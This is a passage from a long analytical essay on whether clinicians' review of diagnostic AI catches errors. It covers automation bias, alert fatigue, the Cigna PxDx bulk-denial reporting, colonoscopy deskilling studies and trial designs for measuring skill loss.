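Colleagues and managers can add to the pressure without giving an order. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a European viewpoint, cites research in which people relied too much on automated output when the system seemed technically advanced or had the institution's endorsement. A hospital endorses a tool by choosing it, paying for it and building it into the record system. Liu and Liu add that once a tool is part of routine practice, clinicians may be expected to use it, so not using it can also have consequences. The viewpoint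 acknowledges little direct evidence from psychiatry.

Clinicians also need a way to act on repeated errors. A radiologist who notices that the software keeps misreading scans from one machine can override it case by case, but that doesn't protect patients whose scans go to other radiologists. Dennstädt and colleagues therefore recommend that the people responsible for oversight have the authority and the technical means to adapt a system or switch it off. Switching it off is realistic only if the department can work safely without it, which is one of the gastroenterology review's conditions for meaningful oversight.

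Researchers have measured very little about when oversight becomes a formality. Some radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected half of the software's flags, so at least in that hospital system clinicians could disagree often. But override logs don't record how many clinicians accepted an output they privately disagreed with. A hospital could find out more by asking its staff, in confidence, how often they had approved an output they thought was wrong.

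### Making the correction count

A reviewer can notice an error, have the authority to correct it and still let it through. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, an essay on Substack, describes a case from London in 2025. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI-generated summary in his record described likely angina and type 2 diabetes. According to the essay, an NHS representative said that a medical summariser, who condenses documents for the record, had spotted problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse questioned the entry the day after the invitation arrived.

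This is a second-hand account of a single case, and the reviewer was checking a record rather than making a diagnosis. Still, the summariser apparently did the difficult part, noticing that fluent text was false, but the correction was not saved. The case would count as a success if the catch rate measured errors noticed, but not if it measured errors corrected.

Intervening is harder when the software does not show every case to a specialist. Shojaei and colleagues describe a system that reads prostate scans, rules some of them out, and sends uncertain ones for manual review. They say users must also be able to override the system and send a case to a radiologist, for example if the image is poor or the output does not fit the scan. But users can do that only after looking at the scan, so the override becomes less useful as the system rules out more scans without anyone looking closely.

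Software that acts by itself creates a further difficulty for oversight. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, considers agentic systems, which can start actions, use other software and coordinate several steps. To oversee one, a clinician may need to know what it has already done, what it will do next and under what conditions it will stop. Suppose such a system suspects a clot, orders a scan and messages the patient. If a physician then rejects the suspected diagnosis, that changes the record, but the scan is still booked and the patient is still worried. For the intervention to be effective, someone must also cancel the scan and correct the message.

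### Why rare errors are harder to catch

AHRQ warns in its brief that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if AI models rarely make errors, and then miss the few that occur. Psychologists call this decline in attention during monitoring the vigilance decrement. The agency draws on research into automation in general and gives no figure for how much clinicians' detection of errors declines.

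Inattention is only part of the problem, because rare errors also make a reviewer's objections less reliable. Take a clinician who catches 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its right outputs. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, as they were in most of Dratsch's experiment, 96% of this clinician's overrides will be right. If only 1% of the outputs are wrong, just 34% will be:

share of overrides that are right = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

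The clinician is equally skilled and careful in both cases, but there are far more correct outputs to object to by mistake. A clinician who discovers that two out of three objections were wrong will sensibly demand stronger evidence before objecting. This lowers the false override rate, but it usually lowers the catch rate too, because some real errors look only slightly suspicious.

The experiments on planted errors had high error rates, so they may overstate how often clinicians catch errors in practice. A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same wrong outputs, but mix them with many more correct outputs for one group.

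### When most alerts are false

Alerts can produce the opposite habit. A clinician who sees many warnings, most of them false, learns to dismiss them. Even a fairly accurate tool can give mostly false warnings when the condition is uncommon.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A tool detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. It produces 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are correct and 98 are false. A clinician who dismissed every alert would be right 86% of the time, but would leave the 16 patients with sepsis whom the tool detected without its help.

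The share of alerts that clinicians override is therefore hard to interpret. Two clinicians could each dismiss 102 of the same 114 alerts, an override rate of 89%, with very different results. One examines each patient, dismisses all 98 false alerts and acts on 12 of the 16 true ones. The other, overwhelmed by alerts, dismisses them at random and acts on fewer than two true ones on average. Liu and Liu suggest that repeated overrides should prompt the institution to review the tool, which is sensible because a high override rate may mean that the tool is poor, that its threshold is badly set or that nobody is reading the alerts.

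Clinicians tend to rely too much on a tool that rarely makes errors and too little on one that often gives false alerts. Changing the alert threshold can replace one problem with the other. Raising it reduces false alerts, so each alert gets more attention, but the tool also flags fewer sick patients, and a clinician who has come to trust it may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. It is hard to predict even whether clinicians will reject more or fewer alerts over time. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected fewer, whereas staff who grow tired of false alarms reject more.

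### How to tell whether review is real

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians approve an AI's outputs, but they can learn almost nothing from that rate about how well clinicians check them. The table uses the earlier example of an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, and assumes hypothetical reviewers and one right answer per case.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Outputs approved | Final error rate |
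|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50% | 1% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Careless | 10% | 1.4% | 98.5% | 2.3% |
| Attentive and restrained | 50% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Never looks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1% |

The attentive and careless reviewers have the same approval rate, though the attentive one catches five times as many errors. The best reviewer approves 99.4% of outputs, so a manager who treated high approval as a sign of laziness would wrongly suspect the best reviewer. The attentive reviewer also leaves more errors than the reviewer who never looks, because the attentive reviewer overrides correct outputs more often than they fix wrong ones.

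Nobody can compare a scan with a report in one second, so a log full of one-second approvals is strong evidence that the review is nominal. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful checking, because the clinician may have left the case open while answering the telephone. Variation in review time is also useful, because a clinician who is really checking should usually take longer over difficult cases than easy ones.

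A hospital can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors in the AI's outputs and counting how many the clinician corrects. It removes the rest before they can affect anyone's care. Small tests are imprecise. If a clinician corrects 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. But more frequent testing may make the clinician more alert than usual, since adding one planted error to every 100 outputs doubles the number of errors that the clinician in the example meets. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or the test will measure how well clinicians spot artificial ones.

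A hospital can use an audit to test whether a clinician is really checking the AI's outputs. Independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved cases, or the hospital waits to see which patients were misdiagnosed. Among 1,000 approved outputs, an audit would find about five errors if an attentive clinician had checked them and about ten if nobody had. Chance could easily produce that difference, even though the sample covers 25 days of one clinician's work. Pooling several clinicians' cases makes the audit more precise, but the combined result doesn't identify a clinician who never checks.

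A hospital therefore needs more than one of these measures. It can use review times to find the worst cases cheaply, planted errors to estimate how many mistakes clinicians catch, and audits to check whether the mistakes they miss are harming patients.

### Bulk sign-off at an insurer

The best-known example of bulk approval comes from health insurance and concerns payment, not diagnosis. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. PxDx compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs the denial.

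Company documents seen by reporters indicated that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Reviewing those at three minutes each would have taken about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more medical directors.

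Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews took place after patients had received care. The company's lawyers argued that the resulting lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how and when Cigna used PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

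Six members of Cigna health plans are suing Cigna in California. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) settled some points, but for most of the others the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do when deciding such a motion. Cigna (2025) then filed its answer to the complaint.

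| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Cigna used PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary | Cigna admits this but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" |
| Doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, at 1.2 seconds each | ProPublica reports this from company documents, and the plaintiffs allege it. Cigna denies it |
| PxDx was used to deny the claims of all six plaintiffs | The court found no real dispute that three of them had claims that did not go through PxDx |
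| Cigna broke its duty to members by using PxDx in place of a medical director's judgment | The court let this go forward for the other plaintiffs, without a trial on the facts |

According to Mondaq, a legal news site, Cigna's plan terms required a medical director to determine medical necessity, so the court did not accept that Cigna was free to leave this to an algorithm. The court dismissed the separate claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

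If the reporting is accurate, almost every condition for effective review was missing. The doctors presumably had the authority to reject a denial, but without seeing the patient's file they had no information on which to do so. They had about a second per case and signed in batches, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The case also shows why a low number of complaints is weak evidence that review works. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Insurers send patients a letter when they refuse to pay, but when an AI and a radiologist both wrongly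 clear a scan, the patient gets no notice that there is anything to dispute.

The insurance case is evidence that reviewers can keep signing off on decisions without really reviewing them, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in diagnosis. A hospital has less reason than an insurer to want quick approval of whatever the software recommends, because a wrong diagnosis can harm its own patients and lead to a lawsuit.

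### Is clinical review largely symbolic?

In a viewpoint in *The Lancet* of 6 June 2026, summarised and excerpted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight offers symbolic reassurance more than real protection. They give three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, a single reviewer presumed to be neutral will miss harms that arise when several kinds of disadvantage combine, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly.

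The claim about clinicians' constraints is backed by the most measurements. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians deferred to an algorithm even when its output conflicted with other information, and Dratsch's, Chen's and Qazi's teams found similar results in their experiments. But clinicians in those experiments still caught about one-fifth to three-fifths of the errors. Their oversight was therefore more than symbolic, though it gave much less protection than patients might expect.

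Heavy workloads could bring the share of AI errors that clinicians catch closer to zero. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to rely on someone always being available for oversight in low-income and middle-income countries, where clinicians see very large numbers of patients. A clinician who sees 100 patients a day, with one AI output for each, would need five hours to spend three minutes checking each output. The clinician is unlikely to do all these checks, but this workload estimate doesn't show how many errors a hurried clinician would still notice. The alternative to this review also matters, because a clinic with so few staff may have no specialist to make the diagnosis without AI.

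Even careful clinicians can fail to notice that a tool is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. Suppose a tool is wrong for 3% of patients in a group that makes up one in 20 of those a clinician sees. A clinician who reviews 200 outputs a week will see ten patients from that group and meet one wrong output among them about every three weeks. No individual could tell from this that the tool is worse for that group than for others, though an analysis of the whole hospital's results might show it. Reviewing cases one at a time is therefore a poor way to discover unequal error rates, however well it protects each patient.

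The rest of the viewpoint is about who should be responsible. It draws on actor–network theory, feminist epistemology and the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of justice to argue that current governance places responsibility on individuals and obscures the role of institutions. It proposes, among other things, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy those systems. The theories may justify these proposals, but they cannot establish how many wrong diagnoses a reviewer stops.

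It would be fair to call review symbolic when doctors spend a second on each case. Whether diagnostic review in general is symbolic depends on how often doctors catch the AI's errors in routine work, which few hospitals can determine.

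## Does working with AI weaken unaided diagnostic skill?

A clinician who can no longer make the diagnosis alone is less able to judge the AI's output, so a loss of skill would lower the share of AI errors that clinicians catch.

A hospital that counts on its clinicians to correct the AI has to care whether they could make the diagnosis without it. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British organization that supplies journalists with scientists' views, includes the view some people may hold that losing this skill doesn't matter if the AI finds more disease overall. It also includes a reply: a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

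The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the lining of the colon with a camera. Computer-aided detection (CADe) puts a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and endoscopists with a higher ADR prevent more cancers. Researchers can switch CADe off and see whether endoscopists' ADR has changed since before they started using it.

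### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced CADe at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

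Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). Several of the researchers have received fees from Olympus, which makes the software, but those fees would hardly bias them towards finding a decline.

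A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022, early in the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres filled the freed places with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas. Among those examined without AI, the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the ADR, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for whether a patient was over or under 60, which doesn't correct for age shifts within those two groups. In 37% of cases, they also didn't know why the patient had come.

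In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) thinks such differences probably still distort the result. She also finds it unclear whether chance alone determined which later patients had a colonoscopy without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*.

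The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period make the result even harder to interpret. Their ADR was 25.3% (186 of 734), a little higher than on the AI-free days but lower than the same endoscopists' rate before they had any AI. This is odd, because a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raises the ADR by about eight points. Two explanations are possible, and the study's data don't show which is correct. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI, regardless of skill. Or the endoscopists may have become less vigilant on all days, and the software made up for only part of the loss.

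The fall also varied widely between centres. The table shows each centre's unaided ADR, with the later rates calculated from the published counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. But Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at Centres 1 and 3 may be due to regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whether or not it uses AI. Regression to the mean explains the overall fall less well, because the four centres were not chosen for their good results in the earlier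 period.

The five women among the 19 endoscopists accounted for much of the drop in ADR. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them examined by the women. Five people are too few to support a conclusion about sex, but their circumstances that winter could have affected the overall result considerably.

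### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

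Endoscopists may miss adenomas because they have lost skill or because they are looking less carefully, and only the second problem can be fixed by looking harder. Recording how long they took to withdraw the camera would have been one way to tell, since a hurried inspection finds less, but the Polish study has no data on this. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case, but the cause affects how long the harm would last and what a hospital could do about it.

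Sánchez searched the literature, found no other direct evidence on lost skill, and classes the Polish result as only a signal. But two other studies have looked for the same effect, and neither found it.

### No decline in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had computer-aided detection (CADe) in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded patient characteristics, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed them.

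To follow skill over time, Okumura and colleagues used a cumulative sum, which is a running total. In a simple version with a target ADR of 25%, each colonoscopy in which the endoscopist finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and each one without subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who is exactly on target produces a flat line. One who finds adenomas in 30% of patients gains five points per 100 colonoscopies. A loss of skill would bend the line downwards.

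The researchers divided the endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate (ADR) before the centre had AI. Those who started at 25% or above kept improving in the rooms without AI, while the rest showed no significant change. Regression to the mean would have lowered the stronger group's ADR, which makes their improvement more impressive.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong because the study had no comparison group who worked through the same years without AI. Endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons, and AI could have slowed their improvement without stopping it. The editorial also notes that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team. The researchers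 excluded about 70% of the patients who had a colonoscopy there, many of them for ordinary reasons such as known polyps.

A dispute about the Japanese data raises a further doubt, about whether the ADR measures the right skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team concede the difference but stress how few cases were involved: 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. (They also give the first figure as 1.8%, though 31 of 2,356 patients is 1.3%.)

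If Henry and East are right, the harm occurs while the AI is on, so their point is not evidence of lost skill. If anything, it is reassuring about these endoscopists' unaided skill. Their point may also mean that the matching failed and sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, which would make the unaided results look better than they should.

### No clear decline in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed before they had CADe, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

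The researchers used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (PDR-5 in the Norwegian quality registry) instead of the adenoma detection rate (ADR). For the experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The change between the first phase and the last was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12).

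The study found no significant change, but it doesn't exclude a fall of five percentage points, which most endoscopists would consider serious. If the starting point is 28.3%, the odds ratios at the ends of the interval, 0.76 and 1.12, would mean a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. The study makes a fall as large as the central Polish estimate unlikely, but only just, since that estimate's odds ratio of 0.69 is slightly below the interval.

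The two results also don't clearly contradict each other. The upper end of the Polish interval, 0.89, is well inside the Norwegian interval. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation that ignores the difference in what the studies measured.

The 0.93 is also not adjusted for changes in the patients. Among the experienced endoscopists' patients, the share who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. About half of these patients have a polyp of 5 mm or more, compared with about a quarter of those who come because of symptoms. That shift alone could account for most of the small fall from 28.3% to 27.2%.

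A more serious weakness is that AI had no measurable effect on the experienced endoscopists' performance while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them were averse to the software, and report that a few found its sound signal disturbing. Endoscopists who pay little attention to the software's boxes can't come to depend on them. The Norwegian study is therefore a weak test of what happens to the skills of endoscopists who rely on AI.

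### Why the three results may differ

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 13, of whom 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| When the unaided ones took place | Before AI, then on AI-free days | In AI-free rooms, over three years | Before AI, then after its removal |
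| Measure | ADR | ADR | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Maintained, or improved among strong detectors | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Comparison group that never had AI | None | None | None |

The ADR and PDR-5 can change independently. A growth counts towards the ADR if it is an adenoma under the microscope, whatever its size. It counts towards PDR-5 if the endoscopist estimates that it is at least 5 mm across, whether or not it is an adenoma. PDR-5 can therefore include serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and which the Polish study mostly left out of its ADR. Pedersen and colleagues mention a conversion factor of 0.68 for estimating the ADR from polyp detection, but it applies to polyps of all sizes.

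If endoscopists who are used to AI started to miss 3 mm adenomas but still found everything larger, their ADR would fall and their PDR-5 would not. The Polish figures fit this pattern, since endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after it. However, those averages are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, and the confidence interval allows for a fall of almost half. Siddique is reassured that cancer detection did not fall in Poland either, but the endoscopists found only six cancers before and eight after, which is too few to show whether detection changed.

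Pedersen and colleagues favour timing as the explanation for the difference. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether and did their last set of colonoscopies over several months. If AI makes people less vigilant for a while, the effect could have worn off among the Norwegians. That would fit the idea that the Polish endoscopists were making less effort, not losing skill.

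It would be less reassuring for oversight than it sounds. Hospitals that buy diagnostic AI mean to keep it, so oversight depends on how well clinicians can judge a case while they are using it regularly. The Polish and Japanese results come from conditions closer to regular use than the Norwegian results do, but they point in opposite directions. The Japanese endoscopists also worked with the software for much longer, so if skill declined steadily with use, they should have lost more of it. Something must have been different about the Polish centres in early 2022, whether the patients, the endoscopists or the way they used the software.

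None of these studies measured how many of the AI's errors the endoscopists caught. If the decline in the Polish study were real, and endoscopists' chance of spotting adenomas that the software missed fell by the same proportion, an endoscopist who used to find 50 of every 100 such adenomas would now find about 39. That would be a considerable loss, but most of the ability would remain.

### Learning with AI from the start

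Never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill at all, is harder to detect than deskilling. Comparing trainees with their own past would not reveal it, because their unaided performance might improve every year and still end up lower than it would have been without AI.

The closest evidence from colonoscopy comes from the seven less experienced endoscopists in Norway. Their PDR-5 was 31.9% before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they lost it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for who had performed each colonoscopy, they found no detectable change in either direction between the first and last phases (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted rates make it look as if the endoscopists learned from the software and kept about half of the gain because the final average comes mostly from those who had higher rates from the start. The three with the lowest initial rates did only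 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

These endoscopists' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. Trainees might be expected to improve in that time, and if so, a lack of improvement would be a bad sign. But Pedersen and colleagues cite Norwegian research in which trainees' ADR stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. Without a comparison group of similar trainees who never had AI, we can't tell which expectation is right. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basics without AI.

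Other research on trainees mostly measures how they perform while using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and found that computer-aided detection (CADe) increased adenoma detection. It concludes that the priority for future research is the effect on unaided performance after training. In one randomized trial, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, 2023), six trainees tended to miss fewer adenomas with AI as their cases accumulated, although their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was no different. This is good for those patients, but it isn't evidence that the trainees had learned to find adenomas without the software.

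The same problem affects trials with language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three written cases, some with ChatGPT-4o and some with traditional resources alone. Students with ChatGPT-4o chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. A gap that wide may reflect only the model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Endodontic Education*, a review of AI in teaching root-canal dentistry, warns that higher accuracy with AI does not necessarily mean students have learned more, and recommends that researchers measure what students retain.

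One small experiment did retest students without the AI, with an encouraging result. In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, 30 medical students learned to find hip fractures on pelvic X-rays, half conventionally and half with software that highlighted the fracture.

| Average accuracy | Conventional learning | Learning with AI |
|---|---|---|
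| Before | 75.9% | 75.7% |
| With AI on | Not applicable | 88.9% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 78.7% | 84.9% |

The students who had used the AI improved by 13 points while it was on and kept nine of those points when it was off. So the software taught them something, but their score with AI overstated what they could do alone. The comparison was not quite fair, because the AI group took an extra AI-assisted test before the final one, and some of their gain may have come from that practice. A few lessons with a tool designed for teaching are also very different from several years of training in a department where AI reads every image first. A trainee who always sees the AI's highlights may not get the practice that comes from being shown one fracture and then having to find the next alone.

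### A trial that would measure skill loss

A better study would compare clinicians who have used AI with similar clinicians who have not, testing both groups at the same time and without AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain how to do this in *Evaluating algorithm-assisted human decision-making over repeated algorithm exposure*. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed how people change with repeated use of the algorithm.

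They define what they call the skilling effect at a time *t*:

skilling effect = average result without AI at *t*, after having AI at every earlier time − average result without AI at *t*, after never having AI

A negative value means deskilling, and a positive one means that people have learned from the AI. Wang and Baiocchi define three other effects alongside it. The immediate effect is what happens when someone first uses the AI. The habituation effect is the difference between first use and use after long exposure. The global effect compares always having AI with never having it, and is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An example with invented numbers shows why separating them is useful.

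| Endoscopist's history | AI on this month? | ADR this month |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | No | 30% |
| Never had AI until this month | Yes | 36% |
| Always had AI | Yes | 34% |
| Had AI until this month | No | 26% |

Here the immediate effect is a gain of six points, habituation reduces that gain by two, and the global effect is a gain of four. The skilling effect is a loss of four points. AI would be improving care while weakening unaided skill, and reporting only the global effect would hide the loss of skill.

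The usual trial, which randomly turns the AI on or off for each patient or each day, could get even the first part wrong. The same endoscopists treat both groups, so even the patients examined without AI have endoscopists who are used to having it. In the example, such a trial might compare about 34% with about 26% and report twice the true benefit. Wang and Baiocchi prove that such trials give biased answers whenever exposure to the algorithm steadily improves or worsens people's results.

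Budzyń and colleagues found that the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on AI-free days in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. They suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may come from worse performance in the group without AI, because earlier AI use had weakened those endoscopists' unaided skill. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the endoscopists in that group had been using AI.

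Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing clinicians to four groups. Some have AI throughout, some never have it, some start without it and receive it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. At each point, researchers compare clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who have not yet had it. Both groups work in the same months, so a suspended screening programme or a change in the waiting list would affect both. Wang and Baiocchi call this design a stepped double wedge, after the shape the staggered starts and stops make on a chart.

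The trial would have to be large. Five periods allow ten possible schedules, so 20 endoscopists would mean about two on each, and a comparison in any one period would depend on the two who had just lost the AI. Detecting a fall in the ADR from 28% to 22% with the usual 80% probability takes roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and detecting a fall to 25% takes about 3,400. Those figures treat every colonoscopy as independent, but endoscopists differ widely (in the first Norwegian phase their PDR-5 ranged from 12% to 46%), so the trial would need more colonoscopies and especially more endoscopists.

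Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for a time with AI and for a time without it. These trials need fewer participants, but the standard design assumes that the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins, and here researchers want to measure that lasting effect. Including a group that never uses AI avoids the problem. Researchers could also keep testing the endoscopists for some months after they stop using AI. If their results recovered within weeks, the decline was probably due to reduced effort, but if they didn't, the endoscopists had lost skill.

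A trial in trainees would have to randomize them at the start of their training, before AI has influenced how they learn. This is easier to arrange in radiology than in colonoscopy, because every trainee can read the same stored images with known diagnoses. After a year or two, the groups trained with and without AI would both read one set of images unaided and another with an AI that was sometimes wrong. The first set would show whether those trained with AI had learned to make the diagnosis themselves, and the second whether they could use that skill to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

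## Which changes to the workflow improve checking?

A hospital can try to make its clinicians catch more of the AI's errors by changing what the screen displays, when the AI's answer appears or which cases reach a clinician at all. Many such changes make people either more suspicious of the AI or more willing to follow it, so the catch rate and the false override rate tend to rise or fall together. In the error formula, raising the catch rate by Δ*c* and the false override rate by Δ*o* reduces the total number of errors only if:

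*e* · Δ*c* > (1 − *e*) · Δ*o*

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, each one-point rise in the percentage of correct outputs that clinicians override cancels out a 19-point rise in the percentage of wrong outputs they catch. Making clinicians warier of every output will therefore usually do harm when the AI is accurate. They need to become warier of its wrong outputs in particular.

### Explaining the AI's answer

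Developers add explanations so that clinicians can see when the AI's reasoning is bad. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested whether such explanations work. The 457 participants, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), each participant saw six AI predictions, three of them from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap,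 which highlights the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on.

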